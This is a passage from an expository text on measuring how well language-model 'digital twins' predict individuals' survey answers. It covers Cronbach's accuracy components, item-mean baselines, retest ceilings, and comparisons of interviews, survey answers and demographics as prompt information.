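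Confusing the components had already misled psychologists. In one study that Cronbach discusses, group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. The researchers took this as insight into the group's attitudes, but the leaders may just have used the right part of the percentage scale more often. In another study, judges estimated what share of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the true shares, and the poorest judges' 0.56. After the researchers disclosed the true difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.77 for the best judges and 0.73 for the poorest, whose main problem had been the lack of a point of reference.

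### When guessing the average is the better policy

Cronbach also worked out how boldly a judge should distinguish between people. For one item, and once the averages are right, the mean squared error is:

error = s_p² + s_a² − 2·r·s_p·s_a

Here s_p is the standard deviation of the predictions across people, s_a is the standard deviation of the actual answers, and r is the correlation between predictions and answers. The error is smallest when s_p = r·s_a, so the predictions should vary less than the answers unless r = 1.

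Cronbach's example is a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose the teacher's estimates correlate 0.40 with the true scores. If the estimates also have a standard deviation of 16, their mean squared error is 307. Giving every pupil the average would reduce the error to 256. The lowest achievable error is 215, which requires estimates with a standard deviation of 6.4. A teacher whose estimates vary as much as real IQs therefore does worse than one who gives every pupil the average, even though the estimates are much better than chance. In general, a judge does worse than predicting the average for everyone once the standard deviation of the predictions exceeds 2·r times that of the answers.

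Cronbach concluded that a judge with poor cues should treat people as if they were nearly alike. He cited evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

The rule creates a conflict for anyone who builds simulated respondents. Predictions must vary as much as real answers to match the range of opinion in a population, but the predictions that minimize error about individuals vary less, and far less when the cues are weak.

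### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Cronbach's critique, together with others from the same years, discouraged research on accuracy for decades. Psychologists who later returned to the subject often worked with two quantities in place of four. Normative accuracy is how closely a judge's predictions follow the average person's answers. Distinctive accuracy is how closely they follow the ways in which the particular person departs from that average. A regression across items can estimate both at once:

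prediction = constant + N × item mean + D × deviation + remainder

N measures normative accuracy and D measures distinctive accuracy. The item-mean baseline has N = 1 and D = 0. The predictor that adds 10 to every true answer has N = 1, D = 1 and a constant of 10. The deviation in this equation is the person's answer minus the item mean. It therefore includes both the person's general tendency to answer high or low and their reactions to particular items, which Cronbach separated.

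Normative accuracy is useful because most people are fairly close to average on most questions. A newcomer who knows only what Ohioans in general think can predict Denise's answers fairly well. But the newcomer would predict the same answers for Walt, so a claim to have simulated Denise in particular needs evidence about D.

### Language models against the item mean

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares language models with the item-mean baseline in four public data sets, using predictions or trained models that the original researchers released. The first set is Twin-2K-500. The second, the Megastudy, comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested twins of the same pool of people in 19 new studies. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments, and the researchers who fine-tuned a model on it kept 40 of them out of the training. The fourth contains GPT-3's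 predictions of four political attitudes in the 2016 American National Election Studies.

| Data set and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Election study, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The baseline won in all four. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their exact definitions differ between data sets, so they can be compared only within a row. For the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues use "normalized accuracy", which is 100 minus the distance between prediction and answer on a 0–100 scale. They do not divide it by retest agreement.

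De-meaned R² is calculated by subtracting the human item mean from each answer and each prediction, correlating the two sets of deviations over all pairs of person and item, and squaring the result. An R² of 5% is less useful than it may sound, because adding the model's predicted deviations to already known item means, even with the best possible scaling, would reduce the typical (root mean square) error by only about 2.5%.

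The models' predictions contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each set of Megastudy predictions to another participant in the same study, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to no more than 0.036% in any of 10,000 trials. Cronbach's formula helps explain why the original predictions could still be less accurate than a constant. An R² of 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, so the predictions should do worse than the item mean once their spread exceeds about 42% of the human spread. The median spread was 63%. This check is rough because Ahn and colleagues scored absolute rather than squared errors. GPT-4.1's estimates of the item averages were also off by 8.6 points per item.

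Accuracy varied greatly between questions. In the election study, R² was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification but 0.05% for patriotism. GPT-3 had been given a political description of each person, so it did well on questions close to that description.

None of the models in the table is recent. In the Megastudy, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had lower de-meaned R² than GPT-4.1, but that comparison did not include the latest generation of models.

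AI twins sometimes beat a baseline of this kind. In Park and colleagues' 2026 results, the best twin was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. That gain closed two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. The twins could draw on long interviews, some of which contained direct answers to scored questions, and most of the questions asked about social and political opinions.

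Researchers seldom compare a model's predictions with an item-mean baseline. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favored using language models in place of human participants. By their criteria, 35 of the papers tested only averages, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. None of those six, which include the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, reported an item-mean baseline. The criteria were strict, and the papers were not a random sample of the field.

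### How much of a deviation is predictable

A low de-meaned R² would be no failure if people's deviations were mostly random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used the 49 repeated items in Twin-2K-500 that have ordered scales with fixed ends. The median gap between the two rounds of answers was about four weeks. They divided each deviation into three parts:

deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

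The person signal is a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all the items. The person-by-item signal is a stable reaction to a particular item, beyond that general tendency. Noise is whatever changed between the two rounds. The two signals are close to what a judge must know to do well on Cronbach's differential elevation and differential accuracy, respectively. In the city plans example, all three neighbors average 50, so they have no person signal, and everything that distinguishes Denise is person-by-item signal.

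The method counts deviations from the mean as signal when they repeat across rounds. If Denise answers 10 points above the mean in both rounds, the 10 points count as signal, but if she answers 10 above in one round and 10 below in the other, they count as noise. Across the sample, deviations in the two rounds correlated 0.612, so stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations and noise made up 38.8%. Of the 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and 6.4 were person signal.

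Noise can't be predicted, so the highest possible de-meaned R² on these items is 61.2%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.78. The twins' de-meaned R² of 5.28% is about 9% of that maximum. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal.

People's own earlier answers to the same items, which the twins never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They fell short of 100% because they contain noise too. Signal makes up 54.8 of the 93.6 points of signal and noise together, or 59%, so 58% is about what one would expect. A predictor that knew people's settled reactions would do better, so 58% is not an upper limit. Having earlier answers is also an unusual advantage, because there are none to use if nobody has ever asked Denise the question.

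The model's accuracy differed greatly between types of question, which the overall figures don't show. Ten of the 49 items asked how far participants supported various policies, much as Denise's income question does. On those, the model recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On 29 others, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgment, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or under 1%. Noise made up 25% of the variance for the policy items and 48% for the 29 others, so a ceiling measured on one set of questions shouldn't be applied to another without checking. Ahn and colleagues had to apply a ceiling from other questions to the Megastudy, because its participants answered each item only once.

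"Stable" here means stable over about four weeks. The ceiling would look too high if participants remembered their earlier answers, and too low if they changed their minds. The analysis also does not explain why the twins missed so much. In Funder's terms, the relevant facts may not have been available to the model, or the model may have had them and failed to detect or use them. A regression trained on other participants' answers to the same items reached an R² of 15.35% using the same records, so the records did contain more information than the twins extracted.

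### How the same twins looked both strong and weak

Assessments of twins built from the Twin-2K-500 records differ widely. Toubia and colleagues reported accuracy close to 88% of the retest benchmark. Peng and colleagues computed a correlation across people for each item and got an average of about 0.20.

The choice of score matters more than any added difficulty in the new questions Peng and colleagues used. Even on the original questions, the twins' de-meaned R² of 5.28% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.23. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original accuracy test, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while the item-mean baseline reached 92.6%. The baseline scored higher even though it uses no information about any individual. It predicts the same answer for everyone on a given question, so it has no within-item correlation.

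Some of the twins' answers were nearly as uniform as the baseline's. In one task, people chose between a safer lottery and a riskier one with a bigger prize. People were divided, but every twin chose the safer lottery, so the twins' accuracy on that item is the share of people who also chose it. On a question about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, compared with about 10% of the people. Uniform answers can also cause errors. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did, so the twins were wrong about most of those who refused.

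Correlating predictions with each person's profile would not have revealed the problem. In the Megastudy, the language model's average profile correlation was 0.35, which might be mistaken for moderate knowledge of each person. Using the other participants' average answer as the prediction gave a higher correlation, 0.415.

### A high R² about something else

A correct statistic may also describe something other than individuals. Liu and colleagues report an R² above 0.88 for questionnaires that language models filled in from 20 personality answers, and conclude that the models "can precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits". But the R² compares two tables of correlations between scales, so a high value means that if, for example, anxious people tend to report more stress, the simulated people do too. It doesn't measure whether the models identified which of the 816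 participants were stressed.

Liu and colleagues chose this score because, they argue, correlating predictions with people's actual scores would be unfair when personality is only loosely related to some of the other scales. That is a good reason to report a ceiling alongside the individual correlations, but the pattern between scales is not a substitute for them. The two kinds of score are related, since models that exaggerated the human correlations more also predicted individuals better.

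Researchers disagree about what the exaggeration means. The correlations simulated by Gemini 2.5, the best-studied model, were 1.42 times as strong as the human ones. Liu and colleagues think the models filter out the noise in human answers, and their experiments with added noise fit this. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues instead that evaluators should count a structure cleaner than human data as a failure. Part of the exaggeration probably has a simpler cause. If a model predicts both stress and resilience from the same few signs of anxiety, the two predictions will move together almost perfectly, even if stress and resilience are only loosely connected in real people. Filtering out noise would help a model predict Denise's answers, but relying on the same few signs would miss what is particular to her stress or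 her resilience. In either case, a researcher who wants to know how strongly stress and resilience are related in the population should not use the exaggerated figure.

### When averages are enough

Some users, such as a city council measuring support for a stadium, need only an average. Ahn and colleagues likewise say that a study of population averages requires accurate averages, while a study of how opinion is distributed also requires the right spread and shape.

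By that standard, the language models did reasonably well. Across the 133 Megastudy items, the average prediction correlated 0.77 with the average human answer. The item-mean baseline doesn't work for this purpose because it needs human answers to the same question.

Whether the baseline is a fair comparison for digital twins depends on the measure. According to Ahn and colleagues, a study by Jia and colleagues left out such baselines because they depend on answers the predictor isn't supposed to have. This objection is partly justified when a model loses on overall accuracy, since the model may have mispredicted the average and not the person. It doesn't apply to within-item correlation, which ignores errors about the average, and it barely applies to de-meaned R². Mispredicted averages do lower de-meaned R², but when Ahn and colleagues corrected for them in the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's score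 rose only from 4.44% to 5.70%. The low score therefore mostly reflects how poorly the model predicted differences between people.

Accurate averages aren't enough for every study of a population. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) offers eleven tests, and researchers choose among them based on what they intend to claim. In one example, a simulated survey gets people's average willingness to switch to an electric car right but doesn't correctly separate the effect of financial incentives from the effect of having a charger at home. The survey would mislead a carmaker deciding between subsidies and chargers.

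### What a claim about individuals should report

This table lists the minimum set of scores needed to support a claim that a system predicts individuals. The values are Ahn and colleagues' results for the Twin-2K-500 twins.

| Score | Value for the twins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with its formula | 72.65 |
| Accuracy of the item-mean baseline on the same answers | 75.56 |
| Retest accuracy on the same answers | 81.63 |
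| De-meaned R² (or the average within-item correlation) | 5.28% |
| Highest possible de-meaned R², from the retest | 61.2% |
| Spread of predictions relative to human answers | 0.58 |

The baseline shows that the twins score lower on accuracy than a constant guess, but de-meaned R² shows that their predictions still capture a little about each person. Without these two measures, accuracy and retest accuracy would suggest that the twins are almost as good as asking people again. The retest ceiling shows that people's answers are consistent enough to predict. The spread of the predictions indicates whether they vary too much given how well they correlate with people's answers. When a question is new and has no item mean yet, researchers can still collect human answers afterward to calculate the baseline, and can also run the same model with an empty profile.

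Studies should report scores separately for each type of question, since a pooled score would have hidden that the twins did relatively well on policy opinions. None of these scores shows how a model arrived at its answer, which Suchecki and Florès consider the more fundamental question.

In the Megastudy, the size of GPT-4.1's errors was mostly unpredictable, which matters to anyone relying on predictions about one person. Consistent differences between participants accounted for 5% of the variation in error size, and consistent differences between items for about 10%. The other 85% depended on the particular combination of person and item, or on chance. A twin that had been close to Denise's answers so far could therefore still be far off on the next one.

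## Which information about a person helps

A twin can be close on one of Denise's answers and far off on the next partly because the facts in its prompt are more relevant to some questions than to others. Researchers can measure how much a kind of information helps by changing only the description of the person and keeping the people, the questions and the model the same. This comparison gives a lower bound on how much the information can help, because a model may fail to use a useful cue or use it incorrectly.

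The best predictor of a person's opinion in a survey is their own earlier answer to the same question. A long interview and a set of answers to related questions are the next best, and about equally useful. Demographics and a paragraph that people write about themselves are barely more useful than always guessing the most common answer. Personality scores and online profiles are harder to rank because the main studies of them measured something other than individual opinions.

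### Five descriptions of the same people

In the most informative comparison, by Park and colleagues, an automated interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each. It worked through 99 scripted questions, starting with the participant's life story and moving on to family, neighborhood, politics, health, money and work, and added about 82 follow-up questions of its own. Other researchers had written the script for the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the United States, so it was not tailored to the test that followed. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played several games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

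In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's survey answers from five different prompts. The demographic prompt gave the participant's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. The "persona" prompt contained a short paragraph the participant had written describing themselves as they might to a stranger. The third prompt contained the participant's answers to the rest of the survey and the personality questionnaire, the fourth contained the interview transcript, and the fifth contained both the answers and the transcript.

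| Information in the prompt | Exact-match accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Retest (the person's own answers two weeks apart) | 79.5% | 100% |

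The gap in the last column is the 20.2 percentage points between the most common answer and retest agreement.

The well-known 85% from the 2024 version was a normalized accuracy. In the 2026 version, normalized accuracy is 83% for interview twins on the older GPT-4o and 88% for those on Opus 5.5. It is 77% for the demographic prompt, even though that method closes only a twentieth of the gap.

Three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded Simile, which sells synthetic respondents, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and several of the results are awkward for it.

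### Why demographics and self-descriptions add so little

A fact about a person can be related to their answer without changing the best guess. For example, if 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favor a policy, "favor" is the best guess for members of either party, so knowing someone's party doesn't improve exact-match accuracy. Party helps only on questions where the most common answer differs between the parties.

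De-meaned R² can detect weaker relationships, and by that measure demographics help a little. Ahn and colleagues compared descriptions of people in the Megastudy that varied in detail, using GPT-4.1 throughout. De-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty description and 2.19% with demographics, equivalent to correlations of about 0.03 and 0.15. Even with demographics, nearly all of the differences between people remained unexplained.

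A model can also use demographics so badly that it is less accurate than a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer. Given the same demographic facts, GPT-4o correctly predicted 56.2% of the survey answers in Park and colleagues' study, three percentage points fewer than that predictor.

The self-written paragraph did no better than demographics at predicting survey answers. One participant wrote about being 20, coming from a working middle-class family in New York City, liking sports and nature, and loving to spend time with family. These details have little to do with views on the death penalty or confidence in banks. The demographic prompt included ideology and party, which are directly relevant to many of the survey's questions. For personality, where ideology matters less, the paragraph was slightly more useful than demographics.

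### What an interview contributes

An interview can help because the participant gives the answer in it. Park and colleagues excluded 27 test questions that the interviewer had asked in almost the same words, such as whether the participant owned or rented a home. Including them raises the accuracy of the twins built from interviews from 69.4% to 72.4%. Participants also answered about one in ten of the remaining 150 questions while talking about something else.

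Opus 5.5 judged that the transcript gave a reasonable basis for inferring the answers to another 31% of a typical person's questions. The researchers had it read 200 participants' transcripts and label every scored question. One participant mentioned having "been on disability for about 17 years", so the model could conclude that this person had no supervisor at work. Another was "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", which is a weaker basis for predicting a view on the death penalty. The demographic prompt also included the person's political leaning.

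The labels come from the same model that made the predictions, so "implied" here means implied as far as Opus 5.5 can tell. With that caution, the coverage was very uneven:

| Type of question | Answer stated | Answer stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

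An interview is therefore a much better source on Denise's circumstances than on her opinions. It still helps a little in predicting opinions she never mentions. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied, the interview twins were 5 points more accurate than the demographic prompt. Park and colleagues don't fully understand why. Perhaps the transcript contains many small hints that are useful when combined, even though none is enough for a confident inference.

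When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the interview transcript, or about 96 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A 24-minute interview on one subject might not do as well, because a random fifth of the full transcript still touches on politics, health, work and religion.

The researchers also replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the participant's way of speaking. Accuracy was 68.7%, which retained more than nine-tenths of the transcripts' advantage over demographic information. The model evidently relied mostly on what people reported about their lives and views, and very little on tone or choice of words.

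A good interview question can bring out useful information about a person. For example, the script includes a question about whether participants have ever had to go without health care they needed. Denise would probably have mentioned the two years without insurance.

### Answers to other questions

Survey answers worked as well overall as a two-hour interview, though they are far more compact. They were better for predicting attitudes, while interviews were better for background, work, religion, social class and well-being. Some of the survey answers were to questions closely related to the one being predicted. For instance, when the model predicted a participant's view of sex before marriage, its input included that person's view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16.

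With survey answers alone, the model was 10 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but adding them to the interview improved accuracy by only 3.4 points. The interview therefore already provided about two-thirds of the benefit of the survey answers. Still, using both sources was more accurate than using either alone in every section of the survey.

Some of the benefit of using survey answers was temporary. Participants had given them in the same round of the study as the answers to be predicted. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against participants' answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell by 1.6 points with survey answers, 0.9 with the interview, and 0.1 with demographics. This is probably because a person's answers in one round share a mood or a way of reading the scale, which has partly gone two weeks later. The interview has a small advantage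 for predicting what a person thinks in general rather than how they answer on a particular day.

In European data, survey answers also helped more than demographics, although the evidence is mainly about the spread of predictions. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, predicted attitudes to retirement and money among people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One set of simulated respondents had seven demographic facts about each person, and the other had about 175 of that person's survey answers, such as how often they felt full of energy. With demographics alone, predictions bunched around the average. On questions that tested financial knowledge, the model produced too few wrong answers and too few "don't knows".

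The longer records reduced both problems but did not remove them. Only simulated respondents built from longer records, in this case answers to an American survey, reproduced an earlier finding that attitudes to risk, thinking about the future and knowledge of retirement planning combine to predict saving. The study is not fully independent of Park and colleagues' work. The two studies have two authors in common, and the insurer AXA, which employs several of this study's other authors, helped to fund Park and colleagues.

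### More information or a better model

In Park and colleagues' study, giving the model the interview instead of demographics improved accuracy more than using a better model did. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points with every kind of prompt. The interview's advantage over demographics fell only slightly, from 9.4 points to 9.0.

A small open model with more information about a person also did better than Opus 5.5 with less. Qwen3.5-27B, without any training on survey answers, reached 69.0% when given both the interview and the survey answers, while Opus 5.5 reached 60.4% with only demographics. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer before answering made no measurable difference in a test on 64 participants.

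The models may not have used all the information in the prompts. The trained predictor, which could also learn from other participants' answers, did somewhat better with the same information.

### Personality as a target and as a cue

Park and colleagues also predicted scores on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants rated themselves on 44 statements, which give a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. Before predicting a person's score on a trait, the researchers removed all of that person's answers about it.

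| Information in the prompt | Profile correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None (average scores for everyone) | not reported | 0.65 |
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Other survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Retest | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The correlations overstate how well the models predict differences between people. They are profile correlations, so a predictor can score well by reproducing a pattern most people share, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. Predictions from demographics could therefore reach 0.73 even though their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the average for everyone. The correlation across people was only 0.56 for the interview twins, compared with 0.86 for the retest. A correlation of 0.56 is good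 for a model that was not given the person's answers about the trait, but it is far below 0.83.

Twins built from interviews and twins built from survey answers were equally good at predicting which of a person's traits were high or low relative to the others, but the survey twins made smaller errors. The interview twins exaggerated the gap between a person's highest and lowest traits, and they were more often wrong about how high the person scored overall. The survey answers probably helped with the overall level because they showed how the person had rated other statements on the same five-point scale.

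The interview helped most with the traits it covered most closely. The script includes questions about stress, depression and anxiety, and the transcripts contained or implied the answers to 84% of the statements about neuroticism, but only 29% of those about openness. The interview cut the average error by 0.14 points for neuroticism and 0.07 points for openness, compared with the demographic prompt.

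It is less certain that personality scores help predict a person's other answers. Liu and colleagues obtained a high R² from Big Five answers, but it describes links between questionnaires rather than individuals. Park and colleagues supplied personality answers only together with survey answers, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Digital twins built from the Twin-2K-500 records, which include personality scores, predicted almost nothing about individual reactions in experiments on biases in judgment. Personality scores may help more with predicting answers about feelings and habits than opinions on taxes, but no result here measures the difference.

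### Online profiles

Social media posts and professional profiles are convenient sources of information because people have already written them. Most researchers have used them to infer personality. In an early example, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated the Big Five personality traits from Facebook status updates, and their estimates correlated 0.29 on average with the users' own scores.

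Newer models have not clearly improved on that. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users. The combined estimates from several runs of both models correlated with the users' personality test scores at between 0.18 for neuroticism and 0.31 for openness, with an average of about 0.25. The interview twins' 0.56 is more than twice as high. The comparison is rough, because the Italian users took a much shorter test and the models were older than those used for the interview twins. Still, it is plausible that interviews help more than posts, because people choose what to post, and an interviewer asks about things they would not have brought up.

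LinkedIn profiles are even more selective because people write them to impress employers. In *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen, who is the greatest and smartest ever*, Härtel, Schuler and Back used machine learning to predict narcissism and intelligence from valid cues in the profiles.

Härtel later applied the lens model to an AI judge. Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, twice rated the owners of 406 LinkedIn profiles on the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence. Härtel compared the ratings with the owners' test scores and with 32 cues coded from the profiles.

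Copilot's ratings correlated 0.24 with measured intelligence and 0.20 with both openness and extraversion. For less visible traits, Härtel found no comparable evidence that the ratings were valid. Copilot's two rounds of ratings also agreed less on some of these traits, correlating as little as 0.31, compared with up to 0.81 for traits that show in a profile. Copilot must also have lacked valid cues or misused them, because by Spearman's formula, ratings with a reliability of 0.31 could still correlate up to 0.56 (the square root of 0.31) with the truth.

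Copilot used the 32 cues with some consistency and some sensitivity to the valid ones, which accounts for the modest correlations. But it also overgeneralized, letting cues affect its ratings of traits they have little to do with. For example, a long list of certificates might be a fair sign of intelligence but not of kindness. As a result of this overgeneralizing, Copilot's ratings did not separate traits clearly. They were also too favorable and covered too little of the scale. A vendor's summary of the study, OwnYourAI's *In the Blink of an AI*, adds that Copilot gave women higher scores for openness although the tests showed no such difference.

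Härtel concludes that using these ratings to choose between job applicants could be harmful. That seems right, because a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96% of the variation in a trait unexplained. The result is less informative about newer models, because Härtel tested only one product based on GPT-4, with one simple prompt.

Predicting people's opinions from their inferred personality loses information both when the model infers the personality and when it predicts the opinion. Suppose a model's estimates of people's openness correlate 0.25 with their actual openness, and openness correlates 0.30 with support for redistribution. If people's profiles are related to their opinions only through openness, the predictions will correlate about 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 with their answers. A post complaining about the price of health insurance would help more than posts that reveal only how open the writer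 is.

### Closeness to the question

These results suggest that a cue's validity depends on the question being predicted, and that a cue tends to be more valid the closer its content is to that question. When the cue is another answer, Spearman's formula can quantify this closeness. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.64. If both answers are to the same question and the person's opinion has not changed, the true correlation is 1 and the observed correlation is 0.64. One answer then explains 41% of the variation in the other. If people's settled opinions on two questions correlate 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.32 and one answer explains 10%. If they correlate 0.2, one answer explains less than 2%. Several moderately related answers can together predict much better than one, but many distant answers may add little.

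Rich descriptions worked better for Park and colleagues than for Ahn and colleagues, partly because Park and colleagues' descriptions were closer to the questions being predicted. In the Megastudy, replacing demographics with the person's full survey record raised de-meaned R² only from 2.19% to 4.44%. The record was long, but the Megastudy asked about new subjects. Park and colleagues' survey twins had answers from the same questionnaire they were predicting, and the interview script covered many of the same topics. The two studies also used different scores and models, so closeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

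A comparison within the Twin-2K-500 data set supports the same conclusion. The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific signal on policy questions but almost none on the other questions, although both results came from the same records and the same model. A person's politics are fairly easy to infer from a long survey record, and probably much easier than whether the person will fall for a particular trick of wording in an experiment.

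Money games are an extreme case. No transcript in Park and colleagues' study directly showed how the participant would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The richer prompts did not reduce its errors on these games.

The most useful information is the person's earlier answer to the same question. In Twin-2K-500, it recovered far more of the question-specific signal than the twins did. An earlier answer becomes less useful as it gets older. Park and colleagues compared the consistency of answers in their two-week retest with published reliability estimates from surveys that question the same people every two years. Consistency was higher over two weeks on 108 of the 131 shared questions. An answer Denise gave in 2022 is therefore a weaker guide to her present view than one from last month, though it may still be better than anything else on record.

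When no such answer exists, researchers have to decide what else to ask Denise. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and they warn that an interview about fashion would not be a cost-effective way to predict exercise habits. A general interview makes sense for a twin that has to answer questions on many subjects. To predict only her answer on income differences, a few questions about taxes, wages and medical bills would probably be more useful than another hour of her life story.

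## How digital twins perform on new questions and tasks

A few questions about taxes and medical bills can help predict Denise's view of income differences, but whoever chooses the questions has to know in advance which view they want to predict. Digital twins appeal to companies and researchers because they could collect one long record of a person and then ask the twin about anything. This works only if twins do well on questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the record.

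### Building and querying a twin

Twin-2K-500 is a widely used public source of such records. Toubia and colleagues began with 2,509 Americans in January 2025, and 2,058 of them completed all four surveys, which took about two hours and 25 minutes in total. The first three surveys contained 500 questions: 279 from personality tests, 85 from tests of reasoning and knowledge, 48 from experiments on biases in judgment, 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price, 34 on economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks, and 14 on demographics. Few of the questions were directly about public issues.

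Suppose Denise had taken part. To build her twin, a researcher puts the survey questions and her answers in a model's prompt as text. The model's parameters don't change, so Denise's twin and Walt's twin are the same model with different prompts. The researcher then adds a new survey, in the same version Denise saw but without her answers, and tells the model to respond as she would. A program checks the output for missing or impossible answers and repeats the request if it finds any. Finally, the researcher compares each of the model's answers with hers.

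In the first test of these twins, Toubia and colleagues left the bias experiments and purchase decisions out of the prompt and had the twins predict them. The twins reached about 88% of retest accuracy, but the item-mean baseline later turned out to do better. Many of the experiments were well known, so the model could have learned their results during training. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

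### Nineteen new studies

The Megastudy put the twins through a harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report on 19 studies that they ran between April and June 2025 with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The topics included hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and the creativity of ideas, and many of the materials were new. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning that they publicly committed to them before collecting the data. They then had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions with three different amounts of information about each person, and added random answers for comparison:

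| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Average within-item correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record (the twin) | 74.8% | 0.197 |

On the distance-based accuracy score, digital twins given a person's full record scored 1.4 percentage points higher than those given no personal data. They scored only 0.2 points higher than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

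The correlations show a clearer benefit. The twins' answers correlated positively with people's answers on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the full record produced higher correlations than demographics did. The model with no personal data scored above zero because some studies showed different people different versions of a question. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is low. If answers followed a bell curve, using the twins to guess which of two people gave the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

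The twins' average answer to a question also differed from the human average, typically by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the human average about as accurately.

Changing the model or its settings made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's records, and Centaur, a model trained to predict human behavior. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which removes most of the random variation from its output. The lens model predicts such a gain when a judge becomes more consistent. A summary about one-tenth as long as the full record, with test scores in place of individual answers, worked about as well as the full record.

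Experts could not reliably predict how the twins would behave. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments, both for people and for twins. The effect among people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

### Which questions went better or worse

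Correlations were higher on outcomes about reasoning and knowledge, how people interact with technology, personality, conflict, and helping others. They were lower on political outcomes, on questions asking for a positive or negative evaluation, and on questions where one answer makes a person look better than another. On this last kind of question, the twins seem to have given the more flattering answer too often.

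The contents of the record probably explain some of this pattern. It has so many questions on personality and reasoning that the outcomes the twins predicted well were often close to something the person had already answered. In one study, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. The twins' ratings correlated 0.555 with theirs, compared with 0.105 for the model given only demographics. The record includes long questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which could plausibly help predict this feeling. Peng and colleagues chose this outcome because the contrast was unusually sharp, so it indicates how twins perform under good conditions rather than typical ones.

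The low result for politics is more surprising, since the twins had done relatively well on the policy questions in the original surveys. But a political question can have little to do with a person's general outlook. One of the new studies examined what people thought of donors who give to both parties, and knowing that someone votes Republican does little to predict their opinion of such donors.

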